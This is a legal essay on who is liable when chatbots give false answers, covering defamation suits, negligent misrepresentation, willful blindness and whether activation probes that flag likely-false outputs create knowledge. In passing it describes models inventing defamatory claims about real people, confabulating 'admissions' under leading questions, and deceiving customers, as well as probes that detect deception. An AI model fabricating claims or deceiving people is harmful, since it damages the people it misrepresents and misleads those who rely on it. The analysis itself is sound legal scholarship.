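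Volokh is very likely right about the admission. Even if nobody manipulated Gemini, it has no obvious way of finding out why its engineers did anything. A model can repeat what it has read about its maker, or produce what a leading question seems to call for. If a probe of Gemini's activations showed that the "admission" registered as true inside the model, that would suggest only that Gemini was not lying, not that it knew its engineers' reasons.

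According to ABA Journal, Starbuck's complaint also quotes a more useful self-report, Gemini's statement that it seemed to have "a specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information when prompted about Robby Starbuck." An expert can test this by asking Gemini about him a few hundred times and repeating the same questions for similar people. If the statement is correct, the test results will be evidence of the tendency, and nobody will need to rely on the self-report.

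### Notice and blocking

In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh argues that a company can come to know about a chatbot's libel through the victim's complaint. A company designing a chatbot almost certainly doesn't know that it will libel a particular person. But suppose a man whom Volokh calls R.R. writes to the company that its chatbot is reporting a criminal case against him that never happened, supported by invented quotations. An employee can confirm this with a couple of searches. The company can then add the false claim to a list and have a separate program check outputs against it before users see them. If the company doesn't do so fairly promptly, and the chatbot keeps repeating the claim, Volokh argues that the company is acting with knowledge or recklessness.

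He compares the company to a bookstore, which can be liable for a libelous book written by others once someone has told it about the libel. He also compares it to a reporter who hears from the subject of a story that the story is wrong and publishes it without investigating.

A filter like this would miss some reworded versions of the claim and block some innocent sentences. Volokh requires only reasonable steps, and a company that takes them would not be liable for knowing defamation. He thinks the company should have to prove it if even those steps are impractical. He is reluctant to make a company investigate when the chatbot accurately repeats a credible source and the subject disputes what the source reported. Volokh repeated the core of the theory in June 2026 in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, a comment on the Munich decision.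 Google plans to appeal that decision, according to Foo's *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026).

A letter has clear advantages over a probe score as a source of knowledge. Its writer knows the truth, identifies the false claim and explains what is wrong with it, and a person at the company opens the letter. A score identifies the suspect answer but gives no reason. People also complain about true reports that embarrass them, though, so letters have something like a false-positive rate. Volokh deals with this by expecting the company to make a basic check, and an employee who reads a high score could make the same check. Once the employee has confirmed the error, it hardly matters whether a letter or a score prompted the check.

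Probe scores could be most useful for false claims that complaint letters don't anticipate. A filter built from Starbuck's letters might have stopped the repeated claim about January 6, but it would not have stopped the shooting story unless he had predicted it. A probe doesn't need earlier examples of a particular false claim, so it could have flagged the story the first time, if Gemini's activations marked it as invented. A company that kept receiving complaints about its model's claims about one person, and also had scores showing that the model was inventing new ones, would find it hard to deny having serious doubts about the next claim.

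### Keene, Wolf River and other cases

A federal court in Illinois has since let a similar case proceed. James Keene went to prison in the 1990s for a drug conspiracy, and while there he helped the FBI gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews described Keene as serving life without parole, in one version for murdering three women. The overviews cited a Wikipedia page that did not say this. Keene complained three times in 2025, and Google allegedly apologized each time and blamed its AI.

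Google relied on *Walters*, but Judge Thomas Durkin found the cases very different because Riehl chose to use a chatbot and had many signs that it was unreliable, while a person who types "Jimmy Keene net worth" into a search engine expects facts. Durkin also thought that citing a source makes a statement look like a summary of something verifiable. The same reasoning could help a fraud plaintiff, because a citation implies both confidence in the statement and a basis for it.

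Keene amended his complaint on October 14, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he has to prove actual malice because the court treats him as a limited public figure, someone prominent in connection with a particular subject. He now alleges that on June 15, 2026, an AI Overview again described him as serving life in prison in Butner, North Carolina, a year after he had complained about that claim. If he can prove this, his case will fit Volokh's theory better than Starbuck's does, because the false statement reappeared after Google had acknowledged the error. He would still need to connect whoever apologized with whoever could have blocked the statement.

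Keene met the stricter federal standard without a chatbot's confession. But the reported arguments at that stage were mainly about whether readers would take the Overviews as fact, so the ruling may offer little guidance on how much notice is enough for actual malice.

There are still few such cases. In Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, Volokh counts the two newest as the eighth and ninth in American courts. In a suit against Google and xAI described by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the plaintiff, Grybniak, objects to outputs that mention securities fraud. Grybniak had settled a regulatory case under provisions that don't require fraud, and says the outputs continued after both companies knew of the error. Notice and blocking would be harder here than with an invented murder, because an employee would need to know some securities law to see the mistake. A probe might also miss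 it if the model had learned to associate such cases with fraud.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has perhaps the clearest evidence of harm. It alleges that a Google AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive practices, and that customers canceled contracts as a result. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* puts the company's claim at more than $100 million and reports that a federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026. A later Quinn Emanuel update said the case was still in the pre-trial phase. Unlike Riehl, the customers had no particular reason to doubt what they read. If the court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company can recover its proven losses by showing that Google was careless, without proving what anyone at Google believed.

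## Negligent misrepresentation: what a careful company would do with the signal

A customer who can't show that anyone at the insurer doubted the chatbot's answer may still win by showing that the insurer was careless. Charles Killion won this way. He sold his Dairy Queen business and put $50,000 into a vacuum cleaner company on the advice of his landlord, Johnny Huddleston. The investment was a scam. Huddleston believed in it and had invested his own money, but he had never looked into his partner's story. He also stood to earn a 32 percent commission. Killion's fraud claim failed, but he recovered the $50,000 for negligent misrepresentation. The Tennessee Court of Appeals upheld the award in *Charles David Killion v. Johnny Huddleston* (Inman, 2001).

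### Who owes the duty, and to whom

Inman applied section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under that section, the plaintiff has to prove that:

1. the defendant supplied information in the course of its business, or in a transaction in which it had a financial interest;
2. the information was false, and the defendant meant it to guide the plaintiff in a business transaction;
3. the defendant did not take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it;
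4. the plaintiff justifiably relied on it and lost money as a result.

The insurer doesn't avoid liability by offering the chatbot for free, because answering customers is part of its business. The answer about burst pipes also stated a fact about the policy, whereas an opinion or a prediction would not support a claim. The insurer could argue that a long trip is a private matter and not a business transaction, but the customer seems to have the better argument, which is that the question concerned an insurance contract.

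To recover the loss, the customer also has to show that a correct answer would have changed what they did, for example that they would have bought extra cover or asked a neighbor to turn off the water. If they would have left anyway and done nothing, the chatbot's answer did not cause the loss.

English law developed a similar duty in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency asked a bank whether Easipower, one of the agency's clients, was creditworthy. The bank gave a favorable reference free of charge, Easipower went into liquidation, and the agency lost £17,000, as Sapienza University of Rome's *Hedley Byrne Heller* recounts. The House of Lords held that a person who gives information can owe a duty of care if there is a "special relationship", meaning that they know, or ought to know, that the other person is relying on them to be careful. According to Skrine's *Mind Your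 Words*, Lord Reid, one of the judges, advised that such a person can decline to answer, answer with a warning that they accept no responsibility, or simply answer, in which case they have to take care.

The agency lost because the bank had given such a warning. *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* argues from the trial transcript that the bank had not been careless, in which case the agency might have lost even without the warning.

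Courts limit who can sue over a careless statement because many people may rely on it. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), investors in a failed computer company sued its auditor. The California Supreme Court held that an auditor is liable for negligent misrepresentation only to people it meant to influence, in a type of transaction it knew about. The court reasoned that liability to every foreseeable reader could be far out of proportion to the auditor's fault, and that investors could protect themselves by commissioning their own audit. Other states have narrower or broader rules. *Onita Pacific Corp. v. Trustees of Bronson* describes one that requires a relationship close to a contract and another that protects everyone whose reliance was foreseeable. The insurance customer should qualify under any of these rules, because the chatbot was answering the customer directly about the customer's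 own policy.

The customer would find it harder to sue the developer in version 2. A developer resembles an auditor in that its client, the insurer, supplies the documents and decides who receives the result. Under *Bily*, the developer of a general-purpose model isn't liable merely because it knows that someone will rely on the model's output. A developer that builds a chatbot to answer questions about home insurance is in a weaker position, because it knows who will rely on the answers and for what. The court's point about self-protection also fits homeowners badly, since they can't commission their own audit of a language model.

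### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The leading chatbot case on this claim is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a dispute over bereavement fares. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. Moffatt bought a ticket from Vancouver to Toronto that day and a return ticket five days later. The chatbot's answer included a link to a page with the airline's actual rule, which did not allow claims after travel. An employee told Moffatt by telephone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee discussed claiming it later. In February 2023, another employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

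Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. He gave carelessness only a few sentences, reasoning that Air Canada had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. Air Canada also pointed to its contract terms but didn't produce them, so that defense failed. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

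No one had to prove what information the chatbot had. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have given scripted answers and had no internal signals to measure.

Lawyers disagree about how much the case matters. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analyzed the problem rather superficially. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, considers it an incremental development of the law. Hedley's description seems fair. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and a small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Rivers never asked how often the chatbot was wrong or what the airline had done to test it. In effect, he treated an unexplained false answer as a careless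 one. An insurer facing a $40,000 claim would probably hire lawyers and offer an explanation for the false answer, and the customer would then need evidence of what the insurer should have done differently.

### Why careless publishers often escape

American courts have been much more forgiving of companies that publish false information to the general public. Two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat, became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British company and hadn't written or edited the book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher (Sneed, 1991). It held that publishers have no duty to investigate whether their books are accurate, and that liability without fault for ideas could discourage people from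 sharing knowledge. It cited similar decisions about a nursing textbook with a harmful remedy and a diet book whose reader died.

*Winter* is of little help to the insurer, because the insurer sold the policy and its chatbot answered one customer's question about it, much as a clerk would. The case is more relevant to the developer of a general chatbot that tells a stranger a poisonous mushroom is edible, but the comparison is still imperfect because the developer's own product composed the answer.

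A probe would also weaken part of Sneed's reasoning. The plaintiffs had argued that the publisher should at least have printed a warning. Sneed replied that the publisher couldn't have known what warnings the book needed without checking the whole text, which it had no duty to do. A probe gives a developer a rough indication, with little effort, of which sentences need a warning. Sneed also accepted that a publisher can take on a duty to check. His example was the magazine *Good Housekeeping*, which was liable for a defective product because it had examined the product and given it a seal of approval. A company that advertises "we screen every answer for accuracy" may be taking on a similar duty.

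Sneed relied partly on the First Amendment, and scholars disagree about whether it protects a chatbot's output. Salib (2024) argues that it doesn't, because nobody with free-speech rights is communicating when a model answers, and the developer has usually never thought of the idea the model expresses. An article in Lawfare instead compares an AI company to a newspaper publisher, since its employees choose the training data and shape the answers. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to treat a chatbot's output as speech "at this stage" of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide (Bambauer, *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*). The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question (*The Listener's First Amendment*).

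Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, thinks the more important question is whether the company owes a duty at all. Without one, a claim fails early, even if the plaintiff could prove carelessness and loss. The University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications summarizes her view in *Negligent AI Speech* (2023). If courts see a chatbot and its user as strangers, they will probably treat the answers like a book or a broadcast. But the company behind a specialized system that acts as a virtual doctor or financial adviser could owe users the duties of a professional. She suggests that courts start by presuming that AI output is like Google search results or mass media.

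The Munich court that ruled against Google in June 2026 instead drew what Live Science's *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* calls "a sharp line" between search results and machine-generated claims. That distinction makes sense, since a generated summary may have no other author to sue. But Bambauer's introduction, on The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, is more cautious than her presumption suggests, warning that the existing rules could turn out too broad, too narrow or both, depending on which comparisons courts choose. The insurer already has a contract with its customer, so any of her comparisons except the one with strangers would support a duty.

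### Disclaimers

The disclaimer under the chat window matters more here than in a fraud case. A customer who ignored a clear warning may not have relied justifiably, or may share the blame. Huddleston argued that Killion should have traveled to Chattanooga to meet the partner before investing. Inman rejected this because Killion had good reason to trust Huddleston. But in Tennessee, a plaintiff who is equally at fault recovers nothing. Repeated warnings also helped OpenAI defeat Walters. In England, a disclaimer protected the bank in *Hedley Byrne*, but Parliament has since allowed courts to disregard such disclaimers if they are unreasonable.

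A general warning probably wouldn't be enough to defeat the insurance customer's claim, because the insurer offers the chatbot so that customers don't have to read the policy or call. A specific message such as "Please confirm this with us before leaving your home empty" would be much harder to ignore. The insurer can't sensibly attach that message to every answer, but it could attach it to the few that its probe flags.

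In *Inevitable Errors*, Lyrissa Lidsky and Andrew Daves propose that defamation law require developers to warn users how common false answers are, and to keep records for a limited time so that victims can prove the damage. The law would treat developers that do this as distributors of information. A warning that 1 percent of answers are false would be less useful to the insurance customer than a warning that the particular answer they received might be false.

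### What the probe costs and what it saves

American courts often decide whether a precaution was reasonable by comparing its burden with the loss it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand stated this test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under it, a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*.

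Suppose the insurer's chatbot answers 200,000 questions a year about cover, and 1 percent of the answers, or 2,000, are false. Most false answers do no harm, because no pipe bursts or the customer asks someone else. If 2 percent of the false answers, or 40, each cost a customer $5,000, customers lose $200,000 a year.

The insurer could run a probe that catches 60 percent of false answers and wrongly flags 2 percent of true ones, and have an employee compare each flagged answer with the policy. If the employee corrects each error in time, this prevents $120,000 of the loss. The probe flags 1,200 false answers and 3,960 true ones. Checking all 5,160 at $8 each costs $41,280, and running the probe costs $20,000, for a total of $61,280. An insurer that won't spend $61,280 to prevent $120,000 in customer losses looks careless.

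The answer changes if the chatbot is more accurate or the probe is worse. The last column of the table uses the rates that Obeso and colleagues measured, where the probe caught 65 percent of false statements and wrongly flagged 10 percent of true ones.

| | 1% of answers false | 0.1% of answers false | 1% false, weaker probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' expected loss | $200,000 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
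| Loss the probe prevents | $120,000 | $12,000 | $130,000 |
| Answers to check | 5,160 | 4,116 | 21,100 |
| Cost of probe and checks | $61,280 | $52,928 | $188,800 |
| Does omitting the probe look careless? | Yes | No | No |

With the better probe, the break-even point is about one false answer in 213. An insurer whose chatbot errs less often than that can reasonably do without the probe. It may have reached that level through cheaper precautions, such as making the chatbot quote the relevant clause, and a court should count those in the insurer's favor. The court should also consider burdens the table leaves out, such as the annoyance to the 3,960 customers who receive a correct answer and then have to wait for someone to confirm it.

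A plaintiff may struggle to get the numbers for the calculation, especially the chatbot's error rate. But Walters lost on negligence partly because he offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done, and a calculation like this is one way to provide it.

### A weak flag can still be worth checking

The same arithmetic applies to a single answer. A false answer costs customers $100 on average (2 percent of $5,000), and a check costs $8. So once the probe is running, the insurer should check any answer with more than an 8 percent chance of being false.

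If 1 percent of answers are false, a flagged answer has only a 23 percent chance of being false, which is poor evidence of knowledge or serious doubt. But that is nearly three times the level at which a check is worth its cost, so failing to check a flagged answer can show a lack of care even when the flag is too weak to prove what anyone knew.

Larger losses lower the threshold further. Suppose that when a false answer about an empty house causes a loss, the loss is typically $40,000 instead of $5,000. Each false answer then costs $800 on average, and checking is worthwhile above a 1 percent chance of error. An insurer whose log shows 124 flags among 400 answers on this subject should probably check all 400, which would cost $3,200, or stop the chatbot from answering such questions until someone has fixed it.

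Checks also give the insurer evidence of care to show a court. In Bloomberg Government, Funk and Anderson advise that companies can use human review of sensitive topics to demonstrate diligence. An insurer that checked every flagged answer and still missed this one has a good defense, because the false answer was among the 40 percent that the probe doesn't catch. The internal signal can therefore help a defendant in a negligence case. It is much less likely to help in a fraud case, where a high score can only hurt the defendant.

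### Would the check have prevented the loss?

A customer who proves that the insurer should have used a probe must also prove that using it would have made a difference. If the probe catches 60 percent of false answers, it would more likely than not have caught this one. A probe that catches 40 percent might also be worth its cost, but a customer with only that statistic would probably lose.

The replay in version 4 can fill this gap, though it does little for a fraud claim. If the expert uses a probe that the insurer could have bought when the customer asked, a high score shows that the precaution would have flagged this answer, and a low score is good evidence for the insurer. A high score from a probe developed two years later would prove very little, since even a careful insurer could not have used it.

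Whether a warning can help also depends on timing. In the insurance example, an employee had about five weeks to warn the customer before the pipe burst. An airline passenger who buys a ticket two minutes after reading the answer would benefit only if the company held back flagged answers.

In version 1, the customer doesn't need a replay because the insurer had already paid for the probe, the score was in its log, and the missing precaution was an $8 check. The customer's case is almost as strong in version 3, because the insurer had shown that it could run the probe. It would need a good reason for switching the probe off, and four false alarms in every five flags is not enough when the one correct flag would have justified the cost.

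### Does it matter what other companies do?

An insurer without a probe will probably argue that other insurers don't use one either. The classic answer is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs towing coal barges met a storm in 1928, and two barges sank. Radio weather reports would have warned the crews to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver, and most tug companies didn't supply one. Judge Hand held the owner liable anyway. He wrote that an entire industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts, not the industry, decide what care requires.

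Common practice is still evidence, because a precaution that nobody uses may be impractical. It isn't much of a defense when the precaution clearly costs less than the losses it could be expected to prevent. Hand could rely on radios being cheap and reasonably reliable. Probes are also cheap to run, but their error rates can change with the subject, the system prompt and the model. An insurer that tested a probe on its own questions and found that it flagged a tenth of the true answers would have a better excuse for not using it than the tug owner had for not having radios.

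A plaintiff can also point to what the company does about other risks. Volokh noticed that OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, described extensive efforts to stop the model from producing offensive content but never mentioned libel. He argues on The Volokh Conspiracy that it might be unreasonable for a company to invest so much in blocking lawful speech and ignore defamation. The same argument would apply to a developer that uses probes to monitor its models in training but doesn't offer the scores to deployers. The developer could reply that a probe built for training transcripts might not work on questions about insurance, and a court would need test results to evaluate that reply.

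Comparing a chatbot's error rate with the industry average is a less useful test of care. Ramakrishnan imagines that nearly all doctors use the same model to diagnose a certain illness. The model's error rate will then match the profession's, so the model can never count as negligent, however many patients it misdiagnoses. Insurers that rent the same few models would have the same protection. A court following *The T.J. Hooper* avoids this problem by considering what the precaution would have cost and prevented.

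For catastrophic harms, Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider going further than Hand did. They could penalize a developer for omitting a specific precaution that even one comparable developer uses, if the omission plausibly led to the catastrophe. This rule would not cover a burst pipe, and extending it to ordinary errors would let the most cautious company set the standard for everyone.

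Volokh writes on The Volokh Conspiracy that negligence law should in theory balance a chatbot's benefits against its harms, but that leaving this to juries may in practice be so unpredictable that companies restrict their models too much. Henderson and colleagues oppose both broad immunity and broad liability, and want the law to encourage investment in particular technical mechanisms that make models more trustworthy. A cost-benefit test could do that if courts applied it to the specific probe and use rather than to chatbots in general.

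### A wider duty for developers

Ramakrishnan wants to close the gap that leaves strangers unprotected when a model cheats them out of money. He would require developers to take reasonable care not to release models that do things that would be fraud, or another serious intentional wrong, if a person did them. He doesn't propose a general duty to prevent financial loss, which would make far too many people liable. For example, someone who teaches a teenager to write software should not ordinarily have to pay for the frauds the teenager later commits.

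He argues that a developer makes its agent rather than just hiring it. He also relies on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a victim of fraud to sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behavior that he might commit fraud.

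Internal signals would be useful evidence under such a duty. A developer whose probes repeatedly flag deception in testing has something like the bank's knowledge of its employee's past. The plaintiff would have to prove only that the developer had reason to expect deception and did too little about it, not that the model was deceiving this customer. As in *Moore*, liability would rest on the defendant's own carelessness, not on the model's state of mind.

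The insurance customer might not benefit, because a chatbot that misstates a policy limit has not necessarily done anything like fraud. But Ramakrishnan also discusses a small business whose customer-service model makes an offer it shouldn't, and a customer relies on it. He sees a plausible case for making a careless developer liable, partly because he doubts that contract or agency law would hold the business responsible. *Moffatt* suggests that the business may be easier to sue than he expects, at least for misrepresentation.

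His other proposal would help plaintiffs who can't get the evidence for a cost-benefit calculation. He argues that when a model clearly malfunctions, the plaintiff should be able to take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. Courts already allow this in some product cases and for some accidents that ordinarily happen only when someone has been negligent. A malfunction could be behavior that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, or that violates a clear expectation of safety. He thinks the rule is needed because developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, and many outside experts have worked for the developers, hold shares in them or depend on them for access.

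His examples are extreme, such as a model that encourages a user to commit suicide. A wrong answer about a 30-day limit is much less obviously a malfunction. Even good chatbots make some errors, so one false answer among thousands of true ones is weak evidence that anyone was careless. If a court did apply the rule, the jury could find for the customer but would not have to. The insurer would then have a strong reason to produce its error rates, probe scores and records of what employees checked. Air Canada produced no such evidence, and Rivers reached much the same result without a new doctrine.

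## Willful blindness: when a company chooses not to look

In version 3 of the insurance example, the insurer had a probe and switched it off before the customer asked about the empty house. No score exists, and nobody at the insurer read a warning. A customer who alleges fraud therefore seems to have little evidence, but courts have long been suspicious of people who deliberately keep themselves ignorant. In 1899 the US Supreme Court considered a law against willfully certifying checks that the account could not cover. It said that a bank officer broke this law if he "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of whether the account held enough money.

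### The deep fryer case

The modern test for willful blindness comes from the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB held a US patent on a deep fryer. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one that SEB had made for a foreign market, so it carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha copied everything except the cosmetic features in order to supply fryers to Sunbeam, an American company. It hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's. He didn't find SEB's patent and wrote a favorable opinion.

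SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent, a claim that requires knowledge of the infringement. Eight of the nine justices upheld a verdict for SEB because the jury could have found Pentalpha willfully blind. The test has two parts:

1. The defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning that fact.

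Pentalpha's chief executive, John Sham, was an inventor with many US patents, and he knew that products for foreign markets usually lack US markings. The justices could think of no reason to withhold information from the lawyer except to claim ignorance later.

The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference to a known risk" as enough. The Supreme Court rejected this because a known risk may be far below a high probability, and a person can be indifferent without doing anything to avoid the truth. A manager at the insurer who never thinks about how the chatbot answers questions about empty houses, but should, is negligent. A manager who knows the answers may well be wrong and leaves the chatbot running is reckless. To be willfully blind, the manager has to think the answers are very probably wrong and do something to avoid confirming it.

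Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, writing that "Willful blindness is not knowledge". He pointed out that a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it isn't so. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft of criminal law, doesn't treat that person as knowing it. Suppose a manager sees 124 flags among 400 answers about empty houses but sincerely concludes that the probe is reacting to the wording of exclusions. Under the Code, the manager doesn't know the answers are false, even if the conclusion is careless.

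### Where the doctrine applies

Willful blindness is well established in criminal law, and by 2011 every federal appeals court except possibly the D.C. Circuit had adopted it. Most ordinary criminal statutes require the defendant to have acted knowingly, and Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, lists willful blindness as one way to prove knowledge. In *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court extended the doctrine to civil patent law. The Court had never before held that willful blindness could substitute for actual knowledge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011). The False Claims Act, which covers fraud on the federal government, includes "deliberate ignorance" in its definition of knowledge.

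It is less certain whether the doctrine applies to ordinary tort claims. State courts define most torts, and they don't have to follow a ruling on a federal patent statute.

This uncertainty matters less for fraud, though. A manager who believes that "Yes, you're covered" is very probably false already has scienter, so a customer who can prove that belief doesn't need the second part of the test. Nor does a public figure suing for defamation who can prove that the speaker had serious doubts about the statement.

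In both claims, avoidance is still useful evidence of what someone believed. The Supreme Court used it this way in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), a libel suit by a candidate for judge against an Ohio newspaper. The paper had printed a witness's accusations without interviewing the other key witness or listening to a tape in its possession. The Court distinguished deliberately avoiding the truth from merely failing to investigate. The insurance customer could similarly argue that nobody would have switched off the probe in version 3 without suspecting what it would find.

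### What the company actually believed

*United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.*, a 2023 Supreme Court case, concerned pharmacies run by the grocery chains SuperValu and Safeway. Medicare and Medicaid often cap what they pay for a drug at the pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. The chains gave many customers discounts but reported their higher retail prices to the government. The plaintiffs had evidence that the chains believed the discounted prices were the correct ones to report.

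A lower court ruled for the chains because their claimed reading of "usual and customary" was reasonable. The justices unanimously disagreed, holding that the chains' own beliefs when they submitted the claims mattered, not what another company might honestly have thought.

An insurer whose own manager believed the flags therefore could not rely on an expert who testifies that a sensible manager might have dismissed them as false alarms. But a manager who honestly trusted the chatbot for poor reasons has a defense, as the directors in *Derry v Peek* did.

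The insurer must also hold the belief when the chatbot answers. If it switched off the probe in March and moved to a much better model in May, the doubts its staff had in March may not apply to an answer the new model gives in June.

*SuperValu* requires slightly less for deliberate ignorance than *Global-Tech* does for willful blindness. The defendant must be aware of a "substantial risk" that a statement is false and intentionally avoid checking. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to prepare its Medicare bills, and a probe flags some of them. If each flagged bill has a 23 percent chance of being false, that is arguably a substantial risk but hardly the high probability that *Global-Tech* requires. A manager who turns off the probe to avoid finding out could expose the hospital to liability under the False Claims Act, though the same conduct would probably not count as willful blindness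 under *Global-Tech*.

The insurance customer can't use the False Claims Act, because the government lost no money. But the Supreme Court has said that the Act's three mental states, including deliberate ignorance, largely track the common law of fraud. That statement is probably the customer's best authority for asking a state court to accept willful blindness in a fraud claim.

### Five ways of not looking

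A company's failure to measure its model's internal signals can be suspicious, unavoidable, or somewhere in between. The table applies the *Global-Tech* test to five such failures.

| What happened | Belief in a high probability? | Deliberate action to avoid learning? |
|---|---|---|
| The probe ran, but the company muted its alerts | Only if earlier alerts had revealed a problem | Yes, unless the aim was to reduce noise |
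| The company built a probe and switched it off on legal advice | Only if earlier results had revealed a problem | Probably |
| Engineers proposed a probe and managers refused in writing | Only if the proposal reported a problem | Arguable |
| A working method was public, but the company never adopted it | No | No |
| No working method existed | Not from a probe | Only if the company avoided other checks |

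Muting alerts is deliberate, but the manager who does it may not believe the answers are false. If 1 percent of the chatbot's answers are false, about three in four of the probe's alerts are false alarms. A manager who checks a few, finds nothing wrong and diverts the rest to an unread folder doesn't think the next alert is probably right. The manager's position is much worse if the alerts had already clustered on answers about empty houses. If the manager had confirmed that those answers were wrong before muting the alerts, the customer could rely on the manager's actual knowledge.

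A company looks worse if it switches off a probe on its lawyer's advice, particularly if the lawyer wrote that the scores could help someone sue. If a court lets the customer see that memo, it is good evidence that the company wanted to avoid creating records. It is weaker evidence that anyone thought the answers were false, because cautious lawyers say this about many kinds of records. Both parts of the test might be satisfied if the probe had run for a month before the memo and flagged 124 of 400 answers about empty houses, and the managers had seen the results. The first part would fail if the probe had never run.

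Whether a written refusal shows willful blindness depends on what the engineers wrote in their proposal. Managers learn nothing new if the engineers wrote only that language models make mistakes and that probes might help. But a test result showing that the chatbot got 18 of 20 questions about empty houses wrong gives managers reason to believe that the next answer will be wrong too.

It is less clear whether a refusal counts as an action. The Supreme Court required "active efforts" to avoid knowing, but it also cited, as consistent with its test, an Eighth Circuit case that treated ignorance as deliberate when a defendant saw strong signs of crime and "intentionally failed to investigate." A refusal that reads "not this year, no budget" is probably just a failure to buy something, whereas "I don't want this in our files" is much closer to what Sham did.

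A company that never adopted a published method usually hasn't deliberately avoided learning anything, since nobody there may have heard of the method. The customer can argue that a careful insurer would have used it, just as the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* should have supplied radios, but that is an argument for negligence rather than willful blindness.

If no working method exists, a company can't be blind to its results. But the important fact is that the answer was false, not that the model carried a signal, and the insurer could discover the error by comparing the answer with the policy. A manager who strongly suspects that the answers about empty houses are false and forbids staff to check them could therefore be willfully blind even without a probe. In version 2, the developer has no copy of the policy, so a probe may be its only practical way to find out whether an answer is false.

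An insurer would come closest to Pentalpha's conduct if it hired an outside firm to test its chatbot without mentioning the many complaints it had received about empty houses. The firm would test other subjects and write a favorable report, which the insurer would show to the court. A jury would find those facts easier to understand than an argument over a probe's false-positive rate.

### Is a statistic enough?

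A company can be certain that its chatbot makes errors without having much reason to doubt any one answer. If 1 percent of the answers from an insurer's chatbot are false, the chance of at least one false answer in 500 is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 percent. The insurer can therefore be almost sure that it is misleading somebody, even though the chance that it is misleading a particular customer with a given answer is only 1 percent.

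The argument for treating a known error rate as knowledge is that the company chose to give the whole set of answers. A clerk forms a belief about each answer, but an insurer with a chatbot makes a single decision about 200,000 answers and can know in advance only how often they will be wrong. If a rate never counts as knowledge, the insurer can avoid liability for knowing falsehoods by automating its answers. If a pharmacist accidentally mixed two drugs in one bin, knew that half the tablets were the wrong ones, and labeled every bottle "aspirin", most people would call the labels dishonest, even though the pharmacist didn't know that any particular bottle was wrong.

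Criminal law already accepts something similar for recklessness. In *People v. Knoller*, which Just Security discusses, a San Francisco woman kept two large dogs that had been out of control or threatened people and other dogs about 30 times before they killed a neighbor. She could not have known which neighbor they would attack, or when, but California's highest court held that awareness of endangering someone's life was enough for the malice that murder requires. After a fire in a Pinto killed three people, Indiana prosecutors similarly argued that Ford executives knew about the flawed fuel tank and disregarded the danger to save money, but the jury acquitted Ford. Both cases depended on whether the defendant consciously disregarded a danger, and neither required knowledge that a particular statement was false.

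The objection to this argument is that it would make every publisher of error-prone material a fraudster. A newspaper editor, for example, knows that tomorrow's edition will contain mistakes. Walters made a version of the argument against OpenAI. His lawyer claimed, according to the ABA Journal, that a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements about others." Judge Cason answered that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Otherwise, she reasoned in a passage quoted on Eric Goldman's blog, OpenAI could not operate ChatGPT at all without being liable for its errors, however careful it was. Willful blindness is harder to prove than negligence, so if a general error rate doesn't prove negligence, it can hardly prove willful blindness.

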